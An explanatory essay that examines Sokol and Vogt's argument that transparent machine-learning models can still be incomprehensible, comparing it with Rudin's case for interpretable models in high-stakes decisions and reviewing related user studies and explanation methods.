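# Kacper Sokol and Julia Vogt's critique of ante-hoc interpretability

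## The paper and the case it answers

In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-Hoc Interpretability for High-Stakes Domains* (2023), Kacper Sokol and Julia Vogt argue that a predictive model can be fully open to inspection and still make no sense to the people who have to rely on it. They consider transparency necessary but not sufficient for understanding a model.

Kacper Sokol and Julia Vogt, two researchers at ETH Zurich, wrote this short position paper for a workshop on Interpretable Machine Learning in Healthcare at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They posted it on 4 June 2023 and revised it on 10 July, changing the last word of the subtitle "Transparency Is Necessary but Insufficient for Explainability" to "Comprehensibility". The new word suits the argument better, since whether a model is comprehensible depends on who is trying to understand it. The conference's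 page for the poster still has the old wording.

The paper responds to Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) urged people who make decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment to stop explaining models that nobody can follow and to use models that people can follow instead. Sokol and Vogt accept much of this, but they disagree that choosing such a model is enough.

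### Models that people can and cannot follow

A predictive model is a procedure that uses facts about a case, such as a defendant's age and number of earlier arrests, to predict an outcome, such as whether the police will arrest that person again within two years. In machine learning, a computer builds the procedure from past cases with known outcomes.

Some of these procedures are simple. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question or the final prediction. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. When the weights are small whole numbers, the linear model is a scoring system, and anyone can work out the score on paper. Rudin prints one for the risk of a new arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for being 18 to 24 at release, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and adds points for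 various kinds of earlier arrest. Someone released at 20 with no earlier arrests scores 1, which corresponds to a risk of 50.0%, while someone released at 45 with none scores −1, which corresponds to 11.9%.

A black box is a model that people cannot follow. It may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, as deep neural networks tend to be, with their many layers of calculation. Or it may be simple enough to understand, but its owner keeps it secret.

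Ante-hoc interpretability usually means building a predictive model from the start so that people can follow it. Post-hoc explanation means training whatever model predicts well and explaining it afterwards, usually with a separate method. One such method is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black box and that people read in its place. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes two camps, one holding that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and the other that black boxes can be explained too. They differ in how they ensure that explanations are faithful, meaning that they correctly describe what the model does.

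### Rudin's argument

Rudin's essay, published in its final form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, belongs firmly to the first camp. By an "explanation" she means, as the field most commonly did at the time, a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. She argues that if this model matched the black box everywhere, it could replace it, so any explanation worth keeping alongside a black box must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust it in any particular case.

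Rudin also points out that a surrogate can give the right answers for the wrong reasons. Most models of reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the American data both are correlated with race, so a surrogate could imitate such a model rather well with the rule that it predicts arrest for black defendants. That rule would misreport a computation that does not use race. Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The fitted model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. COMPAS may not depend on race, except through factors correlated with it. This objection is stronger than the one about the tenth of cases where a surrogate disagrees with the model. People rely on imperfect instruments all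 the time, so raising agreement from 90% to 99.9% might answer that objection, but it would not stop a surrogate from giving the wrong reasons.

An explanation can avoid the problem of imperfect copying by describing less of what the model does, but then it may leave out too much. Rudin's example is the saliency map, an image that highlights the parts of a photograph that a neural network responded to. For one photograph of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Both maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

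Rudin adds two practical difficulties. A judge often has information that is not in the database, and with a black box cannot work out how much that information should change the score. COMPAS, for instance, does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges do not know this. Also, when something goes wrong with a black box that has a separate explanation model, there are two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

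Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes make up for all this by predicting much better, at least for structured data whose features mean something on their own, such as age or number of past strokes. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. But because the team could read the models, they found faults in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition whose organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as the explained black boxes, and one of them, by Rudin's own group, won a prize.

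Images are harder, and she grants that deep learning has brought major gains there. She answers with a neural network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the bird's throat with that of a known sparrow. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network her colleagues derived it from.

She concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She suggests a rule that would bar anyone from deploying a black box for certain decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. She allows that some high-stakes application might need a black box, though she had not encountered one.

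### COMPAS and three rules

Her best-known illustration sets COMPAS against a model that fits in a few lines:

- If the person is male and 18 to 20 years old, predict arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found it in data from Broward County, Florida. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

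share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Trying every possible list would take far too long. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, therefore compute, for each unfinished list, the lowest value that any completion of it could reach. If that is worse than the best list so far, the algorithm discards the unfinished list and everything that would grow from it. When nothing remains to check, the surviving list is provably the best of its kind on the training data.

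Rudin reports that the two models had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives on the Broward County data. By her count, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, which may include socio-economic information, and it requires an expensive licence. The rule list uses only age, prior offences and sex, and is free. On cases not used in training, Angelino and colleagues found average accuracies of 0.665 for CORELS and 0.660 for COMPAS. Both models are therefore wrong for about one person in three, and their errors show similar racial disparities, so being readable does not make a model good or fair.

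The figure of 130 is disputed. The company that owns COMPAS, equivant, said in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that its risk assessment uses six inputs and that the great majority of the others measure a person's needs. It was replying to a 2018 article that had counted 137 inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, agree that the score for violent reoffending depends on at most 26 of the 137, and ask why anyone should collect the rest. The count affects one of Rudin's arguments. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, she argues, more than half of all 130-item surveys would contain at least one mistake. With 26 entries the share falls to about 23%, and with six to about 6%.

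The comparison with COMPAS is weak evidence that simple models can match complicated ones. According to its owner, COMPAS is logistic regression, a standard kind of linear model, on a small set of transformed variables. Rudin herself thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore a black box only because it is secret, and its failure to beat three rules is an argument against the secrecy. Another result from Angelino and colleagues is better evidence for simple models. On the same data, their rule lists were as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

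Rudin and colleagues value the rule list because people can see what it computes and can therefore object to it, but they do not recommend that any court adopt it. A reader can immediately see that it predicts arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with clean records, but for a 19-year-old woman only if she has more than three prior offences.

### Why a simple model might be there to find

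Rudin explains why simple models match complicated ones in many fields by appealing to what she calls the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy on a given data set comes within some small distance of the best. (The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the Japanese film.) These models may differ a good deal from one another, but finite data often cannot distinguish between them. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains some models that a simpler model can approximate closely, and the simpler model is then in the set too. This argument gives a reason to expect that an accurate, simple model exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find one, which can be computationally hard.

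In 2018 this was a conjecture with some formal work behind it. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) gives a fuller account, in which noise is the main cause. When the same facts can lead to different outcomes, as with reoffending or loan defaults, estimates of a model's error become less certain and complicated models perform poorly on new cases. Analysts respond by using only simpler models, and a larger fraction of these are about equally good.

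Rudin limits her argument in the same account. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where problems have little noise. A photograph that contains a chair, for example, always contains a chair. She also calls a model "simple" if it roughly fits on an index card, which includes optimised decision trees and generalised additive models as well as linear models. Generalised additive models add up a separate curve for each input, so that risk can fall with age and then level off.

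### What Rudin means by "interpretable"

Rudin writes that interpretability depends on the domain, so "there cannot be an all-purpose definition". Usually, though, she calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form for one of two purposes. They may want it to be "useful to someone", or they may want it to respect what experts already know about the subject, such as a law of physics or monotonicity, the requirement that a prediction only ever rise as some input rises. For structured data the constraint is often sparsity, meaning few terms, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity is useless for images, because nobody would want a classifier that used only five pixels.

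Sokol and Vogt call this the functional definition. A model needs to meet only one of its two ends, so it could qualify by respecting the physics of its subject even if a given patient or judge could not understand it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) bring people back into a later version of the definition in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, where the constraints are meant to make the model, its predictions or the data easier for humans to understand. They also admit that a model that satisfies the constraints may still not be interpretable enough to use, and that domain experts may have to revise the definition several times.

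Rudin's main position has not softened since. In her April 2026 keynote to a conference of analytics professionals, reported in INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), she told institutions that nothing justifies defaulting to black boxes where outcomes are uncertain and interpretable models perform just as well. But in an interview that August, AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she was content with black boxes for advertising, and for outlining organs in medical scans when a human corrects the outline afterwards. She left large language models as an open problem.

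She also co-wrote *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a ten-author position paper at ICML 2026 that partly agrees with Sokol and Vogt. She and her co-authors still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. But they deny that explainability is a property of the model alone, and they hold that a truthful explanation may still be too coarse to give any insight. They think an explanation has value only if the people who receive it can understand it and act on it. They write this about explanations of black boxes, whereas Sokol and Vogt had made a similar demand of transparent models three years earlier.

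## Why a transparent model may not be understood

Sokol and Vogt find that researchers use "post-hoc" fairly consistently but use "ante-hoc interpretable" to mean two different things. Under the functional definition, which they take from Rudin, a model is ante-hoc interpretable if its form obeys the constraints of its application and domain. Elsewhere the phrase means that a model is inherently transparent or "self-explanatory", so that anyone who wants an explanation can get one by looking at the model.

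A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other. A model of drug dosage might be consistent with everything pharmacologists know about how the body absorbs a drug, but use equations few doctors could follow. A decision tree with three questions might be easy to read but predict that a patient's risk falls as a tumour grows, which oncologists would reject.

The second meaning is still common. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) studies whether people accept predictions more readily when they can see how a model works. It describes interpretable models as ones that people can examine and understand in detail "without additional tools".

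Sokol and Vogt object that both meanings assume an observer, because a model can only be self-explanatory to somebody. Who that observer is usually goes unspecified. The functional definition suits engineers and domain experts, who can check whether a model obeys the constraints and explain to others how it works. Most patients and defendants cannot do this. The people who receive an explanation, whom Sokol and Vogt call explainees, differ in how much they know about machine learning and about the subject of the prediction, so some may not understand a model even when it is open to inspection.

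Rudin could reply that one of her two kinds of black box does not depend on the observer, since she describes it as too complicated for "any human to comprehend". Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, place such models at the far end of a continuous spectrum. Many models lie in the middle, such as a decision tree with thirty branches, which some people can follow and others cannot. The argument about observers applies to these models even if deep neural networks are opaque to everyone.

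### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton had already divided transparency into three properties. As Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, defines them:

- **Simulatability** means that a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own, as when a question in a tree asks whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150.
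- **Algorithmic transparency** concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

A model can have one of these properties without the others. A full decision tree with ten levels contains 1,023 questions. Each may be clear, but nobody can take in the whole tree at once. A single prediction still needs only ten answers, so Lipton suggests that there may be two types of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed to make a prediction. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable. An unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

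Zachary Lipton warns that people can misread a part of a model that seems clear. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include signs of old age or infancy. Someone who can see that weight would still be wrong to take it as the effect of the vaccine.

Sokol and Vogt say that the functional definition covers decomposability and algorithmic transparency but not simulatability. This is a little unfair to Rudin, since her usual constraint for structured data is sparsity, which makes a model easier to work through. But her definition does not require sparsity. Researchers also use Lipton's terms inconsistently. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by his three properties but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the computation from input to output is open, which does not cover training.

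### Explainability as a formula

Sokol and Vogt summarise their view with a formula from Sokol's earlier work with Peter Flach, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol:

Explainability = Reasoning (Transparency | Context)

*Transparency* stands for visible information about the model, such as the questions in a tree. *Context* covers the situation in which someone uses the model and what the explainee already knows. *Reasoning* means interpreting that information in that context, which a person or an algorithm can do, and it should lead to understanding. The vertical bar means "given", as in probability, but the formula is a shorthand and isn't used for calculation.

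The original from 2021 uses "Background Knowledge" where the later paper uses "Context". Sokol and Flach use linear models to show why such knowledge matters. To interpret the weights, a reader must know each feature's scale and how correlations between features affect the weights. A weight of 0.1 for each year of age looks smaller than a weight of 3 for each hospital admission, but 40 years add 4 points, more than one admission does. "Context" also includes the purpose of the explanation. As Sokol and Flach themselves point out, an engineer looking for a fault in a lending model and an applicant rejected by it need different explanations.

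Sokol and Vogt give an example in which reasoning helps little: a sparse linear model whose inputs are embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from something like a doctor's note. Suppose the model multiplies the 17th number by 0.8, multiplies the 203rd by −1.2 and adds the results. Anyone can do this arithmetic, so the model is simulatable once somebody supplies the embedding. But neither number means anything by itself, so a reader can't use medical knowledge to work out why a patient scored high. The model fails Lipton's test of decomposability, which requires inputs that people can interpret.

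This example doesn't show that transparency is insufficient, because the embedding model isn't transparent by Sokol and Vogt's own standard. They later include the data and its features among the things that should be transparent. A better example would be a model that people misread even though every part of it is meaningful.

### A tree that is easy to misread

Consider an invented decision tree that predicts a patient's risk of returning to hospital within a month. It first asks whether the patient is 65 or over. Then, whatever the answer, it asks whether the patient has had two or more prior admissions. It gives these risks:

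| | Fewer than two prior admissions | Two or more prior admissions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 10% | 60% |
| 65 or over | 20% | 70% |

The feature at the root, the top of the tree, is not necessarily the most important one, though a reader might easily think so. Age is at the root here, but being 65 or over adds only 10 percentage points to the risk, while having two or more prior admissions adds 50. Someone could also redraw the tree with admissions at the root and age below, and every patient would get the same risk as before.

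The feature at the root is often a reasonable guess at the most important one, because common training algorithms begin with the question that best separates the training cases. "Importance" can also mean how much of the variation between patients a feature accounts for, which depends on how many patients there are of each kind. Suppose half of all patients were 65 or over, fewer than one in a hundred had two or more prior admissions, and the two features were unrelated. Age would then account for more of the variation, even though its effect on any one patient is smaller. The tree does not contain these proportions, so a reader would have to get them from the data.

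### What people make of transparent models

People make this mistake with real trees. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports this finding from two online studies with 168 participants each. In one, people who worked in education judged models that predict whether a Portuguese secondary-school student will fail. In the other, people who worked in real estate judged models that predict whether a house in King County, Washington, will sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw an interpretable model (a decision tree or a linear regression) and a black box (a random forest). Some saw the black box with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction.

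For each model, participants anticipated its output for one student or house and picked the feature most important to the model overall. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between interpretable models and black boxes on either task in either study. The p-value was 0.296 in both studies for anticipating outputs, and 0.087 and 0.108 for picking features. Participants also rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing.

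The decision tree gave the worst results on the second task. Bell and colleagues report that people tended to choose the feature at the root or at the end of a branch, although the researchers had told them which features mattered most. The answers varied most in the housing study, where 30 of the 76 people who saw the tree chose the size of the living area, 24 the size of the house above ground and 20 the grade of the house. Of the 84 who saw the linear regression, 71 chose the grade. In the education study, 65 of the 83 people who saw the tree chose the student's first-year grade, which was also the most common answer for every other model.

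The researchers admit that the second task had a flaw. They showed participants a particular student or house but asked about the model as a whole, and some people looked for the feature that mattered most in that one case, so the scores are probably too low. A difference may also exist even if it is not statistically significant, especially when each person answers only one question of each kind per model. The study is good evidence that people can misread a tree diagram, but weaker evidence that black boxes are just as easy to understand.

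Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, avoided comparing transparent models with black boxes. They used two transparent models, a logistic regression and a decision tree, and varied what people saw of them. Sokol is one of the researchers, so the study is not independent support for his position. The 200 participants lived in the United Kingdom, and 79% of them had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each saw one of the two models, which predicted the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index, through four types of explanation:

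- **Model architecture** is the model itself, as a drawing of the tree or as an equation with a table of weights.
- **Feature importance** is a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.
- **A decision surface** is a map of how the prediction changes when two features vary and the others stay the same.
- **A counterfactual explanation** is a statement of a change to the input that would have changed the prediction.

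All four were truthful. With each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of them.

On the statements they could settle, participants were right 85% of the time with the decision surface, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model architecture. Guessing between "true" and "false" would also be right half the time. On the statements they could not settle, the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average.

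Participants were slightly less confident about the statements they could not settle, averaging 66.67 out of 100 against 72.36 for the others. But when a statement could not be settled, participants who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who saw that they could not. This difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture. Xuan and colleagues also saw participants assume that the feature at the root of the tree was the most important, as Bell's participants had.

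The result for model architecture bears most directly on Sokol and Vogt's thesis, since participants could see the whole model and did worst with it. Some of the gap may come from the questions, because the researchers had to write different statements for each type of explanation. The participants were also laypeople, and as Sokol and Vogt would expect, a hospital statistician would presumably do better. More educated participants did score higher. Oddly, people who were better at reading graphs did slightly worse on the statements they could settle.

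In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, the position paper that planned this study, Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023) asked whether, beyond some point, access to the raw model stops improving understanding. The finished study cannot show this because every participant received explanations, so there was no comparison group.

In a larger study, *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested whether people can work out the predictions of small models. They gave 340 participants a tree with two or three levels, linear weights for three or six features, or a mixture of both, and asked how an AI system would classify various wines or mushrooms. With the tree in view, participants were right 74.8% of the time for wine and 78.7% for mushrooms. When they had to remember the tree, they were right 63.9% of the time for both, where guessing would give 50%. Weights were about as useful from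 memory as in view, but for mushrooms people did much better with the tree in view than with the weights (78.7% against 65.6%). These figures exclude people who failed a comprehension test that the researchers call straightforward. 300 people failed it, nearly half of those who took it.

Participants found it harder to change an outcome than to predict one. Asked to alter one property of a wine so that the AI system would classify it differently, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and only 26.8% with the tree. Not all of the failures were their fault, because the AI system was a neural network, and the trees and weights were surrogates that agreed with it in 90% of cases. A change that flipped the tree's classification might not have flipped the network's. The prediction scores are a better guide to how well people read small models, though even someone who read the surrogate perfectly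 could have scored only about 90%.

Neither format was best for everything. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) raises a similar issue about generalised additive models. Many of these models predict about equally well but have differently shaped curves, and the paper addresses how to choose the one that best serves a particular user's needs. If interpretability were a property of the model alone, there would be no reason to consider the user.

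### Whether understanding requires transparency

Sokol and Vogt also claim that transparency is necessary, but Bell's results seem to count against this. Participants anticipated outputs best when they had a black box, with SHAP in the housing study and without it in the education study. Bell and colleagues compare this to television, since many people know what a television does and how to operate it without knowing how the images get to the screen.

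Whether this counts as understanding depends on the definition. Bell and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can accurately predict and understand a model's output. Sokol and Flach distinguish between functional and structural understanding, using "functional" in a sense unrelated to Rudin's definition. Someone with a functional understanding of a light switch knows that flipping it turns on the bulb, while someone with a structural understanding knows that the switch closes an electrical circuit and can apply this to other circuits. Sokol and Flach add that someone may reproduce a process without understanding it.

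The difference matters most in unusual cases. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. A doctor who could predict the model's output for ordinary patients would have had no warning of this but could have found it by checking how the model used asthma.

Sokol and Vogt claim only that transparency is a prerequisite for understanding how a model operates, so people who can predict its outputs without that understanding are not counterexamples. But this narrow claim is almost true by definition, because nobody can know how a model works without some information about its workings. The formula has the same weakness, because it includes transparency in the definition of explainability and so assumes that transparency is necessary.

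Bell's participants did have some of this information. Before the tasks, the researchers told everyone, including the people who had a black box, how important each feature was to the model overall. In Sokol and Flach's account, transparency is a property of insights like this one, and the system an insight describes may be a black box. In 2023, however, Sokol and Vogt made the much stronger claim that the predictive system itself must be transparent. If only the insight has to be transparent, people can partly understand a black box, and the case against black boxes has to rest on Rudin's argument that explanations of them may be false. If the whole model has to be transparent to the explainee, then someone who is given a clear and true reason for a hidden model's decision has understood nothing about how the model reached it, which is hard to believe.

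*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) presents a system designed to let a lender explain each refusal truthfully without letting competitors reconstruct its model. The model is a set of rules, and it refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. An explanation counts as faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that the applicant met, even if it adds other conditions that are true of the applicant. If the rule is "income below 5,000", the lender may tell a 19-year-old that the reason was "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". The model would refuse everyone who fits this description, but a competitor would not learn that it also refuses older people with the same income.

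The applicant would not learn this either, and might wait until she is 21 to apply again. Zhong and colleagues defend the longer explanation by arguing that the lender could have split the rule into one for each age group without changing any decision. That makes the explanation truthful, but the applicant could still misread it. Xuan's participants often drew conclusions that a truthful explanation did not support.

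In 2018 Rudin counted proprietary models as black boxes, but here she and her co-authors call a secret model interpretable. The lender can see all of the model's rules and the applicant cannot, so its transparency also depends on the observer. The applicant can receive a true reason without seeing the rules, though the lender must see them to guarantee that the reason is true.

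## Where ante-hoc interpretability ends and post-hoc explanation begins

Sokol and Vogt's second argument is that even the explanation of a transparent model is in a sense post-hoc, because a person still has to interpret the model after it is trained. They point out that a reliable algorithm could interpret it instead, which would help people who lack the skill to do so themselves. If the algorithm's explanation of the model is true, it doesn't matter that it was produced after training.

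The argument blurs the line between ante-hoc and post-hoc only if "post-hoc" means "produced afterwards". Rudin uses the word for a second model built to explain the first, and she objects that the second model may be wrong about the first, no matter when the second was built. The argument therefore does little to refute her. It does imply, however, that a hospital with a transparent model can use software to explain it and still be sure that the explanations are true.

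### Extracting a rule from a large tree

One of Sokol and Vogt's examples is a decision tree too large for anyone to grasp. A tree with ten levels can have up to 1,024 leaves (the end points that contain its predictions), but an algorithm can still collect the tests on one patient's path and print them as a rule. If the path tests age twice, the algorithm can merge "over 40" and "65 or over" into one condition. A doctor who doubts the rule can check it by following the path. Sokol and Flach had already suggested this approach in 2021 for trees too deep for people to reason about.

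Even this rule may be longer than necessary. Suppose a hospital uses the small invented tree about age and prior admissions to flag every patient with a risk of at least 50%. For a patient aged 70 with three prior admissions, the path gives the rule "65 or over, with two or more prior admissions". But the tree flags everyone with two or more prior admissions, so the age condition is redundant.

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove that a path can contain arbitrarily many redundant conditions, even in a tree of the smallest possible size. They found redundant conditions in trees from textbooks and in trees that algorithms had optimised to be sparse, and they provide fast algorithms for removing them. The remaining conditions form an abductive explanation, a set that guarantees the prediction but would not if any condition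 were removed. In this example, the abductive explanation is "two or more prior admissions".

*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) goes further and concludes that decision trees should be explained instead of serving as explanations, and *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls their interpretability a misconception. These conclusions follow only if "interpretable" means that explanations are short, an assumption that Izza and colleagues state openly. A path with a redundant condition is still true. Whether a condition is redundant also depends on what the hospital reports. If it reports the risk instead of a flag, age matters, because the patient's risk is 70% at his actual age but would be 60% if he were under 65. Still, the result supports Sokol and Vogt in one respect, because an explanation that an algorithm computes after training can be shorter than the one in the model's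 own structure and just as exact.

### A counterfactual from two leaves

Sokol and Vogt also suggest using two adjacent leaves of a tree to make a counterfactual explanation. In the small tree, the 70-year-old with three admissions is in a leaf with a 70% risk. The adjacent leaf, for people aged 65 or over with fewer than two admissions, has a 20% risk. An algorithm can therefore report that the model would have predicted 20% if this patient had had fewer than two prior admissions. It can read both figures directly from the tree without estimating anything.

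However, the choice of counterfactual depends on how the tree is arranged. If admissions were at the root instead of age, the leaf next to this patient's would be the one for people under 65. The algorithm would report that the risk would have been 60% if the patient had been younger. Both statements are true of the model, but the one about admissions is much more informative. In a larger tree, the adjacent leaf might contain the same prediction, so a good algorithm has to search beyond it.

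Someone could also find the first counterfactual without looking inside the tree, by entering the patient's details again with one admission instead of three. Repeating this for every number of admissions and plotting the results gives an individual conditional expectation curve, which shows how a model's prediction for one person changes as one feature varies. For this patient, the curve is at 20% for zero or one admission and 70% for two or more. Sokol and Vogt describe such curves as post-hoc but truthful, since every plotted point is a real prediction.

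Sokol and Vogt reject post-hoc explanation for medicine because nobody can guarantee that it is truthful. But a conditional expectation curve consists of a model's real predictions, even when the model is a deep neural network, so this reason cannot rule out every explanation of a black box.

A better reason to prefer the transparent model is that its structure shows which cases a statement covers. The leaf in the tree assigns a 70% risk to everyone aged 65 or over with two or more admissions. Someone who can only query a black box learns its prediction for a 70-year-old with three admissions, but can't be sure what it would predict for a 71-year-old.

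A true statement about the model may also mislead people about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate model does not show what causes the outcome. Accuracy only means that the model's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness only means that the explanation matches the model. Neither shows that the model reaches its predictions the way nature produces the outcomes. They write about opaque models, but this is also true of the small tree. Prior admissions may predict a return to hospital because sicker people are admitted more often, in which case turning someone away from hospital would not make them healthier.

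### Provenance and translucency

Sokol and Vogt propose classifying explanations by two properties instead of by when they are made. One is provenance, which is where the information comes from. An explanation is endogenous if it comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features. It is exogenous if it comes from a separate model, such as a surrogate, or uses a different representation of the data.

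Lineage is how a model contributes the information in an explanation. An explanation has high translucency if it uses the model's structure, parameters or training data, and low translucency if it uses only the model's responses to different inputs.

Sokol and Vogt do not draw a table, but the two properties give four combinations:

| | High translucency | Low translucency |
|---|---|---|
| **Endogenous** | A counterfactual from two adjacent leaves of the tree that makes the prediction (example from the paper) | An individual conditional expectation curve (example from the paper) |
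| **Exogenous** | A rule from one path of a surrogate tree (the paper mentions surrogates, but not this use of them) | The change in a neural network's answer when someone covers part of a photograph (not in the paper) |

Sokol and Vogt associate the functional definition of ante-hoc interpretability with the top left cell. The other three cells contain what people usually call post-hoc explanation. A counterfactual from adjacent leaves of a decision tree therefore counts as ante-hoc, even though an algorithm produces it after training.

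Surrogates show why where an explanation comes from matters more than how it is extracted. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) describes LORE, which explains one decision of a black box by generating similar cases, recording the black box's decision on each, and training a decision tree on them. The tree's path for the original case provides a rule, and paths that lead to a different decision provide counterfactuals. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses a similar procedure on a surrogate tree and looks for counterfactuals that change as few conditions as possible.

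This is almost the same as extracting a counterfactual from the age-and-admissions tree, but the guarantee is weaker because LORE's rules are certain to agree only with the surrogate tree, which may disagree with the black box. High translucency does not help, since only the surrogate's internals are visible.

The photograph in the last cell is exogenous for a different reason. *LIMEtree*, a method by Sokol and Flach, divides a photograph into segments that people can recognise, whereas the network works with pixels. In an example from *LIMEtree* (2020), when three segments of a photograph of a dog are hidden, including the one with its ball, the network predicts "volcano" with a probability of 17%. This accurately describes what the network does with the altered photograph, so exogenous explanations can be true. But it reveals little about how the network classified the original.

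The guarantee for endogenous explanations also requires the extraction algorithm to be correct, a condition Sokol and Vogt leave implicit. Rudin complains that a black box with an explanation model gives people two models to troubleshoot, and a hospital with an extraction algorithm likewise has a second program to check. With a transparent tree, though, staff can check one counterfactual by following two paths. Checking that no smaller change would have worked is harder, because it can involve every leaf.

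### How much of this Rudin already accepts

Rudin does not seem to have published a reply to Sokol and Vogt, so her likely answers can only be inferred from her other writing. She agrees with Sokol and Vogt on the main practical questions. All three reject surrogates as explanations for high-stakes decisions and prefer models with a constrained form. Sokol and Vogt call the functional definition the best suited to healthcare, although they want to extend it.

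Rudin's statement that "explanations must be wrong" is about a separate model that imitates a whole black box, and which could replace the black box if it were perfect. It doesn't rule out Sokol and Vogt's claim that a post-hoc explanation can be truthful. The counterfactual about the 70-year-old contains only two of the tree's predictions, so it could never replace the tree, and nothing in it is false. Rudin might not call it an explanation, since she suggests calling methods that show how predictions vary with the features "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Those terms fit a conditional expectation curve well.

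Rudin had also already accepted Sokol and Vogt's point about large models. In Appendix D of her essay, she describes a lending model made of rules, like the one in her later paper with Zhong and Chen. Even if the model had hundreds of rules, the lender would have to show a rejected client only one that the client met, such as having at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades. Sokol and Vogt credit Rudin with this observation but say that researchers have largely overlooked its implications.

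Rudin's example assumes that the lender doesn't have to justify approvals. Explaining an approval would be much harder, because a client is approved only if none of the denial rules apply. A decision tree doesn't have this problem, since every prediction has its own path.

The later paper comes even closer to Sokol and Vogt's position, because an algorithm chooses the extra conditions that the lender adds to each explanation by solving an optimisation problem. Zhong and colleagues consider the result completely faithful, although the algorithm computes it after training. Yet they mention counterfactuals alongside surrogate methods and say that post-hoc explanations are not faithful. That claim is too sweeping, because anyone who can run the model can check that a counterfactual is true. Their other complaint, that such explanations are incomplete, is fair.

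Sokol and Vogt are partly unfair to Rudin when they say the functional definition neglects most audiences. Her definition allows a model to qualify by being "useful to someone", and in Appendix D she considers what a client needs to see. But she doesn't specify who "someone" is, so a model useful only to its engineers would qualify.

Some of Rudin's objections to explanations of black boxes also apply to truthful extracts from transparent models. One is that an explanation can leave out too much. A client who learns that one of the lender's rules for refusal applied to her might fix that problem and be refused again under another. Zhong and colleagues would warn her that there may be other reasons, but she still wouldn't know what they were.

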